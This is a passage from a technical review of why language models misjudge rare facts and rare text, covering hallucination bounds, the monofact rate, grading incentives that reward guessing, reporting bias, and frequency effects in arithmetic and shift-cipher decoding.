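Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, which are small, older language models, on synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, and the monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The training used the ordinary next-token loss, so the results apply more to base models than to assistants. Models trained on data with fewer monofacts learned faster and generated fewer false statements. But with the sample size fixed, a training set with fewer monofacts usually contains fewer distinct facts and repeats each one more often, so the comparison can't show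 that the monofacts themselves caused the errors.

The bound also suggests that making a model miscalibrated could reduce its errors. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating a small part of the training data to make the model overconfident about it. In some bigram models, adding an extra count for 312 of 5,000 rows halved the rate of false statements. With the smaller T5 model and a monofact rate of 27.65%, they trained normally for two thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each. False statements fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed near its level before the change, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

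In GPT-2, by contrast, repeating examples late in training led to more false statements, while repeating them early led to 8–10% fewer. Early repetition made no difference to T5's final rate, and repeating examples both early and late helped neither model. The bound doesn't explain why timing should matter, so it is hard to predict how the method would affect a current model.

The reduction in false statements also doesn't mean that the models learned more facts. Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes a model produce more statements it has learned well and fewer where it can't tell true from false. They warn that the model may then bring up the repeated facts too often.

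Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, give a reason to expect this trade-off. They argue that a model's rate of false statements depends on how much of its output lies outside its training data, whether or not the model is calibrated. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, if there are a million unseen statements for every fact, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the output outside the training data is false. Miscalibration can therefore reduce errors substantially only by making the model repeat its training statements more.

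They also point out that the theory defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement that never appears in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. Das and Srivastava tested simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the rate of new output closely tracked the rate of hallucination. But their judges decided only whether a generated text could be a review, so the test provides little evidence about factual errors.

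### Unseen statements that are true

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that known scientific results make some untested ideas more plausible than others. They therefore consider it wrong, in science, to assume that nearly every unseen statement is false, which would leave a model almost unable to discover anything. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. If every statement on the frontier has a 20% chance of being true, a model that guesses among them should make one discovery for every four false statements.

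A model's probability of making a discovery can't exceed the total probability it gives to unseen statements. The monofact rate estimates what that total should be. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that the expected probability of a discovery is at most β times the sum of the monofact rate, the calibration error and a small sampling term. They also prove a lower bound that rises with the monofact rate.

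They tested this with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, two assistants that they fine-tuned further, so the results aren't direct evidence about pretraining. For the main task, they used the Materials Project, a public database. The training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot, and the test materials first appeared in a September 2025 snapshot. The model received a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and had to give the exact formula. A monofact here was a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen, with only one example in the training data.

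The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b found the right formula in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Monofact rate in training | With crystal structure | Without crystal structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

Removing the structure made the task harder but barely changed the gain from monofacts, which was 6.5 points with the structure and 6.7 without it. Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range. The rise from 21.3% to 22.5% is about as large as its standard error. Discoveries also increased with the monofact rate in a second task, where the models had to find a single DNA edit that would change gene activity in a specified way.

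Uzunoglu and colleagues also checked whether the variety of the training data could explain the result. They raised the monofact rate from 0 to 40% while keeping 5,000 element sets and 10,000 examples, and discoveries still increased. This is a better control than Miao and Kearns had, but raising the rate also made the data less even. Every set had two examples when the rate was 0%, but by 40% there were 4,000 sets with one example and 1,000 with six.

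The study also calls for caution because it counts sets of elements that appear once, while the theorem concerns individual statements that appear once. About 72% of the test materials had element sets absent from training, so training on many sets with one example each may simply have prepared the model better for the test.

When the researchers tested the model on unseen materials from the same snapshot as the training data, a higher monofact rate led to both more errors and more discoveries. On the newer materials, 98–99% of the model's answers were already formulas it had not seen in training, and a higher monofact rate made more of them correct. When the researchers repeated the training data three or five times, calibration error rose with the monofact rate and the gain in discoveries disappeared.

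### Why guessing survives post-training

Developers don't have to leave an assistant as calibrated as its base model. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, although it would be a poor model of text. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They blame the hallucinations of assistants largely on benchmarks that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

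Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average by guessing at random, so guessing is the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. The random guess then averages about −9 points, while an answer that is 95% likely to be right averages +0.5. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, repeats the argument about grading.

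The incentive is real, but it is less clear how many errors it causes. In a talk, Vempala called the work of Kalai and colleagues entirely theoretical. It shows which answers earn the highest score, but not how strongly developers train for those scores. Claude Opus's score on Li's questions fell as its refusals became more common. This supports the claim that caution lowers scores, but it also shows that some developers evidently accept lower scores.

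### False statements and deception

A base model can be as well calibrated as its training data allow and still produce false statements about rare facts, so these errors alone are not a sign that it is disposed to deceive. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the birthday is in autumn. The answers vary as guesses would, and nothing about them suggests that the model had the right date and withheld it.

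An error rate above the monofact rate doesn't show deception either, because limited capacity and mistakes in the training text also add errors. It is less clear whether an assistant is being deceptive when it states a guess as a fact. Kalai and Vempala cite research in which a model's probabilities or internal activity often reveal that it is making something up. The assistant's confident wording can then mislead a user about how uncertain the answer is, but training that rewards guesses is enough to explain the wording. Better evidence of deception would be a false answer to a question that the same model reliably gets right in other circumstances.

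## The probabilities given to rare sentences and rare events

The monofact rate predicts how much total probability a calibrated model gives to unseen statements, but not how the model divides that total, or whether a rare but ordinary sentence gets the share it should. Measuring this requires the true probability of each sentence, which nobody knows for English. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, therefore trained models on text generated by another language model, whose probabilities were the true ones by definition.

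### An artificial language with known probabilities

LeBrun and colleagues trained a GPT-2-medium from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The sentences this model generates make up the artificial language. The team sampled them at a temperature of 0.85, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely (a 70–30 choice between two words becomes about 73–27), and included this adjustment in the true probabilities.

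They then trained new base models on one million of the sampled sentences. Some were GPT-2 models and one was an LSTM, an older type of neural network. For each of 500,000 further sentences x, they calculated the estimation error,

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x),

where p_L(x) is the sentence's true probability in the artificial language and p_M(x) is the new model's estimate. A negative error means that the model underestimates the sentence.

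One of the sampled sentences is "to me, the fisheries are in the midst of a global financial crisis." Its true log probability is −41.5, or about one in 10¹⁸ if the logarithms are natural. If a new model gave it a log probability of −46.5, the error would be −5, and the model's probability for the sentence would be about 150 times too low. Even "so what's going to happen?", at −17.4, has a probability of only one in 36 million. It would probably not appear in a million training sentences, so the test mostly uses sentences that were not in the new models' training data.

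### Underestimated sentences and overestimated nonsense

The new models underestimated the probabilities of most test sentences, and the errors grew at an increasing rate as the sentences became rarer. GPT-2-medium did slightly better than GPT-2-small, but the difference was usually within the margin of error. The models did not have this problem with sentences from their training set. By about the fifth pass through the data, GPT-2-medium gave those sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, however rare they were. The errors on test sentences never reached zero, and the gap in error between common and rare ones stayed about the same.

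A model's probabilities must add up to one, so a model that underestimates rare sentences must overestimate other strings. LeBrun and colleagues found no overestimation of common sentences. They then damaged each test sentence up to 30 times by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing random tokens, which produced 15 million mostly ill-formed strings. The model overestimated the probability of these strings, and of strings of tokens drawn entirely at random. Rarity alone doesn't determine the direction of the error, since the model tended to underestimate intact sentences and overestimate heavily damaged ones with the same true probability.

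A model that spreads its probability too evenly can still underestimate rare sentences, because even a rare sentence is far more probable than a typical string. With a vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁷⁰ possible strings of 15 tokens, and almost all of them are nonsense. A sentence with a probability of one in 10¹⁸ is among the most probable of these strings, so a model underestimates it by giving slightly too much probability to the rest. Suppose a model gives 2% of its probability at every step to tokens that don't fit. It then assigns a 15-token sentence about 74% of its true probability, and a 60-token sentence about 30%.

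The team trained GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large and an LSTM on 60 fresh batches of 500,000 sentences, 30 million in all. As the models saw more data, their errors fell at first and then seemed to level off, still well above zero for rare sentences. Errors fell further for the two GPT-2 models than for the LSTM.

But the evidence for a true plateau is weak. LeBrun and colleagues found that the relative change in error from one batch to the next eventually fluctuated around zero. By then, each batch added less than 2% to the data. If the error were still falling in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.3, the last batch would reduce it by only half a percent, which would be hard to see. Doubling the data would still reduce it by about 19%.

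Finally, the team varied the temperature of the artificial language from 0.70 to 1.15. At lower temperatures the language has lower entropy, so its next token is easier to predict. The models underestimated the probabilities of its sentences more at these temperatures, even though their average loss was much lower. A model can therefore have a low loss on easily predicted text and still make large errors on individual sentences.

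### What is guaranteed and what is not

The average underestimation would have appeared with any imperfect model. To get the average error over sentences drawn from the true language, weight each error by the sentence's true probability:

average error = Σ p_L(x) [log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)]

= −Σ p_L(x) log [p_L(x) / p_M(x)] = −KL(p_L ‖ p_M) ≤ 0.

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a model that gets anything wrong about the language underestimates that language's sentences on average.

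If a phrase continues with "tea" 70% of the time and with "coffee" 30%, a model that gives each word 50% has an error of −0.34 on "tea" and +0.51 on "coffee". Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these average −0.08. A model that gives "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10% has errors of +0.25 and −1.10, which average −0.15. Both averages are negative, but the first model overestimates the rarer word and the second underestimates it. The derivation therefore doesn't determine how the error varies with rarity, but the experiment provides evidence on this. The derivation also doesn't determine where the lost probability goes. The second model moves it to the common word, but LeBrun and colleagues found that their model had moved it to nonsense.

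### Sentence length

Long sentences are usually rarer than short ones because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Each extra token also gives the model another chance to make an error, so rarer sentences could have larger errors simply because they are longer.

LeBrun and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They multiplied the average error per token by sentence length and compared the result with the actual error. The actual error was worse for long sentences, so a constant error per token can't explain all of it. But they didn't compare common and rare sentences of the same length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from anything else about long sentences that might make each token harder to predict.

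Sentence length also complicates the temperature result, because the researchers compared sentences of equal probability across languages. Judging by the models' average loss, a sentence with a log probability of −60 has roughly 24 tokens in the lowest-entropy language and 11 in the highest-entropy one. The models may do worse on the lowest-entropy language partly because its sentences are about twice as long at the same probability.

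In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) show how this kind of comparison can mislead. They trained small models on strings from probabilistic automata, simple machines that move between states with fixed probabilities and emit a symbol at each move. One such machine generates either a run of a's or a string with an odd number of b's. Making the second kind rarer also changes the average length of the training strings. If a model then does badly on strings with b's, the cause could be too few examples, the change in length or the difficulty of the rule.

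To isolate the effect of the number of examples, the team sampled training sets in which a chosen feature occurs an exact number of times, whatever the machine's other probabilities. They compared this method with the usual one, which takes samples as they come and correlates frequency with error. The two methods disagreed in all three settings, and in one the correlation pointed in the opposite direction from the causal effect. The experiment also offers another explanation for plateaus, which is that a model can have plenty of examples but be poorly suited to the rule. As strings with an odd number of b's became more numerous, a transformer's error on them stopped falling, while an LSTM's error dropped to about a tenth of the transformer's.

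The rarity curve in the artificial language is correlational. It shows that rare sentences have larger errors, but it is unknown how much of the difference would remain if only their frequency changed. LeBrun and colleagues add that text from a GPT-2 model is probably less structured than real language. But their main results also held at a temperature of 1, with a pretrained model as the source of the language, and with pretrained models as the learners. Since every learner trained on another model's output, the experiment also resembles one round of the process that can lead to model collapse.

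### Larger base models

The largest network in these tests, GPT-2-large, has fewer than a billion parameters. Nobody knows the true probabilities of the text that larger models learn from, but these models can be tested indirectly. If a base model matched human writing, the text it generates would be as predictable to it, on average, as text by people. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) made this comparison for four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters, using Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems.

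The models' own text was less predictable than human text, and it became steadily less predictable as it went on. For articles and stories, this gap in predictability shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times as large has a gap only about 11% smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so a model ten times as large has about half the gap.

The proposed explanation is that a model sometimes generates a token it has seen only once in training. That token then becomes part of the context, which is now unfamiliar, and the next prediction gets worse. In a simple version of this theory, the probability of generating such a token is proportional to

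m^(1/α − 1),

where m is the number of training examples and α measures how quickly word frequencies fall with rank. For ordinary text α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps. For the code, α is about 1.5 and the predicted exponent is −0.33. Cao and colleagues caution that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship firmly.

Their results are consistent with base models giving too much probability to continuations people would not write. They also suggest that, for ordinary prose, increasing scale reduces this problem only slowly. Instruction tuning, by contrast, made the models' text more predictable, and the largest models' text became more predictable than human text. It also made the models worse at predicting human text.

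Scale does help models predict rare words in human-written text. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation...*, a study of reading times, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) found that larger models and models trained for longer predict rare words so accurately that their predictions match human reading times less well, especially on the rarest words. This improvement is compatible with a persistent gap in generated text, since one bad token in a long passage can spoil what follows.

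### Rare words and grammatical choices

A model that underestimates the probability of a rare sentence may still rank that sentence correctly against an alternative. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests this with pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. It builds on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 types of pair, in which a model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *FreqBLiMP* rebuilds every type with common, rare and very rare words. In one pair, "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" is grammatical and "Andrea isn't responded by Irene" is not. A version with very rare words contrasts "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" with the same sentence using "lolled" instead of "lugged".

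The common words occur between about 3 and 300 times per million words of text, and the very rare ones occur between once every 6 million words and once every 60 million. These figures come from a general word list, because the developers of most of the models have not published their training text.

Across seven base models with up to 72 billion parameters, the average log probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest. At that rate, a five-word sentence becomes about 400,000 times less probable. Sentences with rare words really are rarer, so this drop is not an estimation error like the one measured in the artificial language. A typical word in the very rare group is about 160 times less frequent than one in the common group, which by itself should lower its log probability by about 5. If between a third and a half of the words in a sentence are this rare, a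 perfect model would show most of the same drop.

Rare words barely changed the models' grammatical choices. Accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points, from about 76–79% with common words to 74–78% with very rare ones. Both sentences in a pair contain rare words, so the loss of probability largely cancels out. The drop in accuracy didn't grow consistently with model size. Qwen2.5-7B lost the least accuracy and Gemma-4-31B the most. The drop remained when White and Arase compared sentences with equal numbers of tokens, so sentence length doesn't explain it.

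The average change was small, but accuracy changed a lot on some types of sentence. It fell by 14 points on one type of passive sentence and by 7.5 points on pairs that depend on whether a noun is masculine or feminine. Choosing between "lugged" and "lolled" requires knowing that one can lug a thing but can't loll it, and a model can learn this only from text that uses those verbs. Accuracy mostly held up when a visible ending shows which sentence is correct, as with singular and plural. It rose by 9 points on one type where a misleading noun stands near the verb, perhaps because rare nouns affect the model's choice less.

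People also did worse when the words were rare. Three native speakers judged a sample of pairs, mostly of the types on which the models had declined. On those types, when they made a choice, they were right 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones, and they answered "cannot decide" twice as often with the very rare ones. After White and Arase removed the items that people found unclear, the models' drop on these types, measured by asking whether each sentence was acceptable, shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

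The probabilities of post-trained models were less informative. When scored by sentence probability, the base version of Gemma-4-31B averaged 77.4% and the instruction-tuned version only 58.9%. But when the researchers asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable, the tuned version scored 88.3% and the base version 81.1%. The tuned version had kept the knowledge, but the probabilities it gave to bare sentences no longer showed it. Choosing between two given sentences is also a weaker test than producing the one correct answer, as in deciphering a coded message.

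### Rare events that are common in text

So far "rare" has meant rare in text. Events that are rare in the world can be very common in text, and then the errors go in the opposite direction. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) named this problem reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, where they counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. For people, "was late" occurred 369,000 times and "was on time" only 24,000 times. Phrases such as "my eyes" were about 390 times as common as phrases such as "my spleen", although nearly everyone has both.

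Their crash figures let us directly compare how often crashes happen with how often text mentions them. The table lists these figures and adds each vehicle's share of the total for the three vehicles.

| Vehicle | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Share of crashes | Mentions in web text | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 97.7% | 1,748,832 | 66.7% |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 2.3% | 269,158 | 10.3% |
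| Airplane | 83 | 0.002% | 603,933 | 23.0% |

A base model that learned these phrases with zero estimation error would still give airplanes 23% if someone used it to estimate which kind of vehicle a crash involved. That is about 12,000 times their real share. The comparison is crude, since the web text covers other years and countries and many pages discuss the same accident, but no plausible correction would remove a factor that large.

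Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the distortion. First, the philosopher Paul Grice observed that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more, so people mention "a man with one leg" but not "a man with two legs". Second, people write about what interests them, whether or not it is surprising. Reporters covering a forest fire describe the houses destroyed and say little about the chipmunks. The bias varies between genres, so a model trained mostly on news would learn a different picture of daily life from one trained on novels.

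If a base model writes more often about murder than about breathing, that reflects how often each appears in its training text, not a liking for violence. A model could in principle still learn some of what people leave out, because text also contains indirect evidence. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.

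### Do models correct the bias or amplify it?

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared models' scores for human actions with the actions' real frequencies, estimated from published US statistics. They gave the models prompts such as "The person is" and looked at the scores of verbs for actions ranging from blinking and eating to being murdered. They tested GPT-2 XL, which predicts the next token, and BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks and so are not base models in the sense used here. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real frequencies, where zero is a perfect match. It was 2.94 for counts from web text, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2 XL.

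All three models' estimates were further from reality than the raw counts. They were more accurate than the counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated the frequency of dying and other rare events even more. Shwartz and Choi conclude that the models amplify the bias in their training text.

The evidence for amplification is weaker than the evidence for bias. The web counts came from different text than the models were trained on. The researchers point out that BERT's high score for dying may reflect Wikipedia's many articles about dead people. A fair test would compare each model with its own training text. The prompts are also an odd way to measure frequency, because almost nobody writes "The person is" to say what people do most often. A model that matched its training text perfectly could still give high scores to "dead" or "missing" after those words.

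Colors allow a simpler test, because people can say what color a thing usually is. Shwartz and Choi also tested colors, but took the correct answers from Wikipedia, where the most common color for a banana is green. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik and colleagues (2021) collected judgments from people instead. On most of their measures, the colors mentioned in text matched those judgments less well for objects with one typical color than for objects with several, as expected from reporting bias.

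Larger models did better when Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked GPT-3 and Google's PaLM for the typical colors of objects (*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, 2022). The researchers conclude that very large models can overcome reporting bias that comes from words appearing side by side. Presumably a large model learns from other passages that ripe bananas are yellow, even if "green banana" is the more common phrase.

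*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf et al., 2022) found that models separate possible from impossible events better than likely from unlikely ones. One explanation the paper offers is reporting bias, in which writers describe unlikely events so often that these look about as probable as likely ones, but hardly ever describe impossible events.

Base models often give an impossible sentence a higher probability than an unlikely but possible one when the impossible sentence's words are more closely related. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested base models on pairs such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". An explorer could conceivably write a ticket and a brake could not, but "brake" is more closely related to cars. On pairs like this, no model did better than chance at giving the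 possible sentence the higher probability, and many gave it to the impossible sentence more than half the time. In the Pythia family, whose models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither larger size nor longer training raised accuracy above chance, although both improved it on the easier comparisons. The models were more accurate when the possible word was common and less accurate when the impossible word was common.

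These failures show that a sentence's probability is a poor guide to whether the event it describes could happen, but they don't show that the models misjudge how likely the sentence is to be written. People hardly ever write either sentence about the parking ticket, and nobody knows which is more probable in English text. The test also covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do.

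Scale does not seem to fix some omissions in training data, even when a model learns from more than text. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions. A person who posts a photo is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it or say who stands to the left of whom. In LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, about 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

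The models did badly on questions about position, number, negation and the order of events, with open models averaging 54 points below people. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages did not solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues explain that colors are easier because black, for example, looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, so a model can learn the color from one and apply it to the other. But "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so examples of one teach little about the other. Asking caption writers for the missing information did help. Given more specific instructions, they mentioned number and position two to three times as often for the same photos, and models trained on such captions improved.

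## Ciphers and arithmetic with common and uncommon answers

A base model that matched its training text perfectly would write about airplane crashes far more often than they happen, so its output alone can't show that it has made a mistake. Tasks with exact answers avoid this problem. The product of 23 and 18 is 414 no matter how rarely people write that number, and a coded message has one correct decoding even if the result is an odd sentence. If a model does worse when the numbers or answers are rare in text, and the rare cases aren't also harder, its sensitivity to frequency is an error.

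### Arithmetic with common and uncommon numbers

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-J-6B and two smaller GPT-Neo models. All three are base models trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text. The researchers counted how often each whole number appears in the Pile, and how often it appears within five words of a term such as "minutes". They then asked the models to add or multiply pairs of numbers, or to convert lengths of time between units, usually after a few solved examples. For each task, they subtracted the accuracy on the least frequent tenth of terms from the accuracy on the most frequent tenth.

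The table shows the results for GPT-J-6B after eight solved examples.

| Task | Average accuracy | Gap between most and least frequent tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 points |
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 points |
| Minutes to seconds | 49.9% | 72.1 points |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0 points |

Even the rarer numbers in the test appear millions of times in the Pile, so the model had seen all of them often.

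Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and difficulty probably explains part of the gap. The most frequent tenth contains only about ten numbers, probably including 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by. Difficulty less easily explains why accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24 than for 23. In converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, the gap fell from 38.8 points after two examples to nothing after eight. Frequency seems to have stopped mattering once the model had learned the rule, although the researchers acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong terms for this task.

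*Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) controlled the answers instead. In many real collections of numbers, the share that begin with the digit d is about log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. The team found a similar skew in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model. They then built seven sets of mathematics questions whose correct answers use every digit equally often. Mistral-7B, one of six open models they tested, often used the digit 1 more than 12% of the time, when 10% would have been right, and used 8 and 9 too little. The first wrong digit in its incorrect answers was even more likely to be small. When asked to double the last number in a list ending in 1.81 and 8.26, an instruction-tuned Llama model treated 1.81 as the last number.

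*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) offers weak evidence in the other direction. It found no clear advantage for frequent numbers in embedding models, which represent text as lists of numbers rather than generate it. But it inferred each number's frequency from the model's internal representation instead of counting how often the number appeared in the training text.

### Common tasks, answers and inputs

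McCoy and colleagues predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that a language model would do better on a task that is common in text than on an equally complex task that is rare. They also predicted that it would do better when the correct answer is probable text, and that the probability of the input would matter too, but less. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their results are about post-trained models.

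The main example is the shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". People use this shift in online forums to hide spoilers, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in C4, the web collection used in the trivia experiments. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the test sentences with each of these shifts, but less than 3% with any of the other 22.

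The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on this and other tasks.

| Task | More common case | Less common case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding with a shift of 1 or 2 | 82% | 2% |
| Sorting words in alphabetical or reverse order | 80% | 32% |
| Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, or using a similar formula with no special meaning | 33% | 0% |
| Decoding a probable or improbable sentence (shift of 13) | 51% | 13% |
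| Reversing a list of words to give a probable or improbable sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a probable or improbable sentence (shift of 13) | 21% | 11% |

The probable sentences came from a news site. The team made the improbable ones by replacing some words with unlikely alternatives and then shuffling the order.

Two further comparisons make it less likely that the uncommon cases were harder in themselves. C4 contains about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order, but it contains about as many mentions of ascending order as of descending order. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order. In a counting task, the models were much more accurate when the correct count was a common number than when it was one or two higher or lower. A list of 30 letters is no easier to count than a list of 29, but "30" is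 much more common in text.

### A likely and an unlikely decoding

In one test, McCoy and colleagues made each sentence improbable by changing a single word. One sentence became "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" A shift of 13 turns "own" into "bja" and "owl" into "bjy". GPT-4 received the version ending in "bjy" but decoded that word as "own".

This error fits McCoy and colleagues' Bayesian argument for why mistakes favor common answers. Here the prior is how probable each word is before the model sees the code, and the letters are the noisy evidence. In terms of odds,

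P(own | letters) / P(owl | letters) = [P(own) / P(owl)] × [P(letters | own) / P(letters | owl)].

Suppose "own" is 10,000 times as probable as "owl" after "a bridge of their". Suppose also that the model decodes letters well but not perfectly, so the letters favor the correct word by only 1,000 to 1. For "bjy", which decodes to "owl", the odds are then 10,000 × 1/1,000, or 10 to 1, in favor of the wrong word, "own".

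| Encoded word | Correct word | Evidence for the correct word | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| bja | own | 1,000 to 1 | 10 million to 1 for "own" |
| bjy | owl | 1,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 for "own" |
| bjy | owl | 100,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 for "owl" |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a model with the same decoding skill can get a likely word right and an unlikely one wrong. More precise decoding corrects the error even if the prior stays the same.

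GPT-4's errors fit this account. On the sentences with one changed word, it produced the ordinary version more often than the correct one. For example, it wrote "others" instead of "otters" and "big" instead of "beige". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, its answers had little connection to the message and were often famous sayings, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. However, this evidence comes from the model's output, so it doesn't show what calculation produced the answers.

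### Word frequency in the output layer

Researchers have traced word frequency to particular parts of smaller models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied the last step of GPT-2, a base model, and of BERT. At this step GPT-2 gives each word w in its vocabulary a score, which it then converts into a probability:

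score(w) = h · e(w) + b · e(w).

Here e(w) is a list of numbers that represents the word w, and h is a rescaled summary of the text so far. The list b doesn't depend on the text, so b · e(w) is a fixed bonus or penalty for each word.

In the smallest GPT-2, this bonus had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency. Removing b made common words less probable and rare ones more probable, and it raised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest versions of GPT-2, the divergence rose only to 0.17, so b matters much less in larger models.

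A fixed bonus should matter most when the context gives little information. Suppose b gives a common word a score 3 points higher than a rare one. If the context favors the rare word by 5 points, the rare word is about seven times as probable as the common one (e² ≈ 7.4), but if the context favors it by only 1 point, the common word is about seven times as probable.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured predictions on ordinary web text, so using their result to explain cipher errors is an inference. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) provides more direct evidence about uncertainty. It found that a model's predictions move closer to the overall frequencies of tokens as they become less certain, and it identified individual neurons that help cause this. Shao and colleagues found that small digits gained most of their advantage in the last layers of the network. Disabling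 a small number of neurons that favor particular digits corrected some of the wrong answers.

Word frequency can't be the whole prior, though. When decoding with a shift of 2, GPT-4 once wrote "decryption" instead of the correct and far more common word "decision". The instructions were about ciphers, which presumably made related words more probable.

It is also unclear how much of this bonus survives in an assistant. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the bonus came to match word frequencies in the abstracts more closely, but its correlation with the original frequencies fell only from 0.78 to 0.73. This result comes from one small model and one round of extra training.

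Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured the prior in small instruction-tuned models by giving them random letters and asking which shift had produced them. The letters gave no evidence for any particular shift, but each model favored some over others. Gemma 3 4B gave most weight to a single shift, perhaps because Caesar used a shift of 3, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts. Both models presumably learned from a lot of similar web text, so the frequency of each shift in text probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

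### Practice as a rival explanation

A model may also do better on frequent items because it was trained on more examples of them. This is the best explanation for the effect of the shift. GPT-4 had to produce the same 100 sentences with every shift, so the probability of the answers can't explain why it succeeded with a shift of 1 and failed with a shift of 2.

Practice could also explain part of the effect of the answer's probability. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model has probably seen the encoded form of "time" more often than the encoded form of "emit". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a finding that the parts of a network that copy earlier text work less well on rare tokens, although the copying rule is the same for every token.

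GPT-4's accuracy fell by three quarters when the sentence it had to produce by decoding was improbable, but by only about half when the sentence it was given to encode was improbable. If practice with particular words were the whole explanation, the two drops should be about the same, because encoding and decoding use the same pairs of plain and encoded words. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4 was bad at encoding any sentence. Its errors are better evidence for a prior, because too little practice with "owl" would explain a mistake on that word but not why GPT-4 wrote "own" instead.

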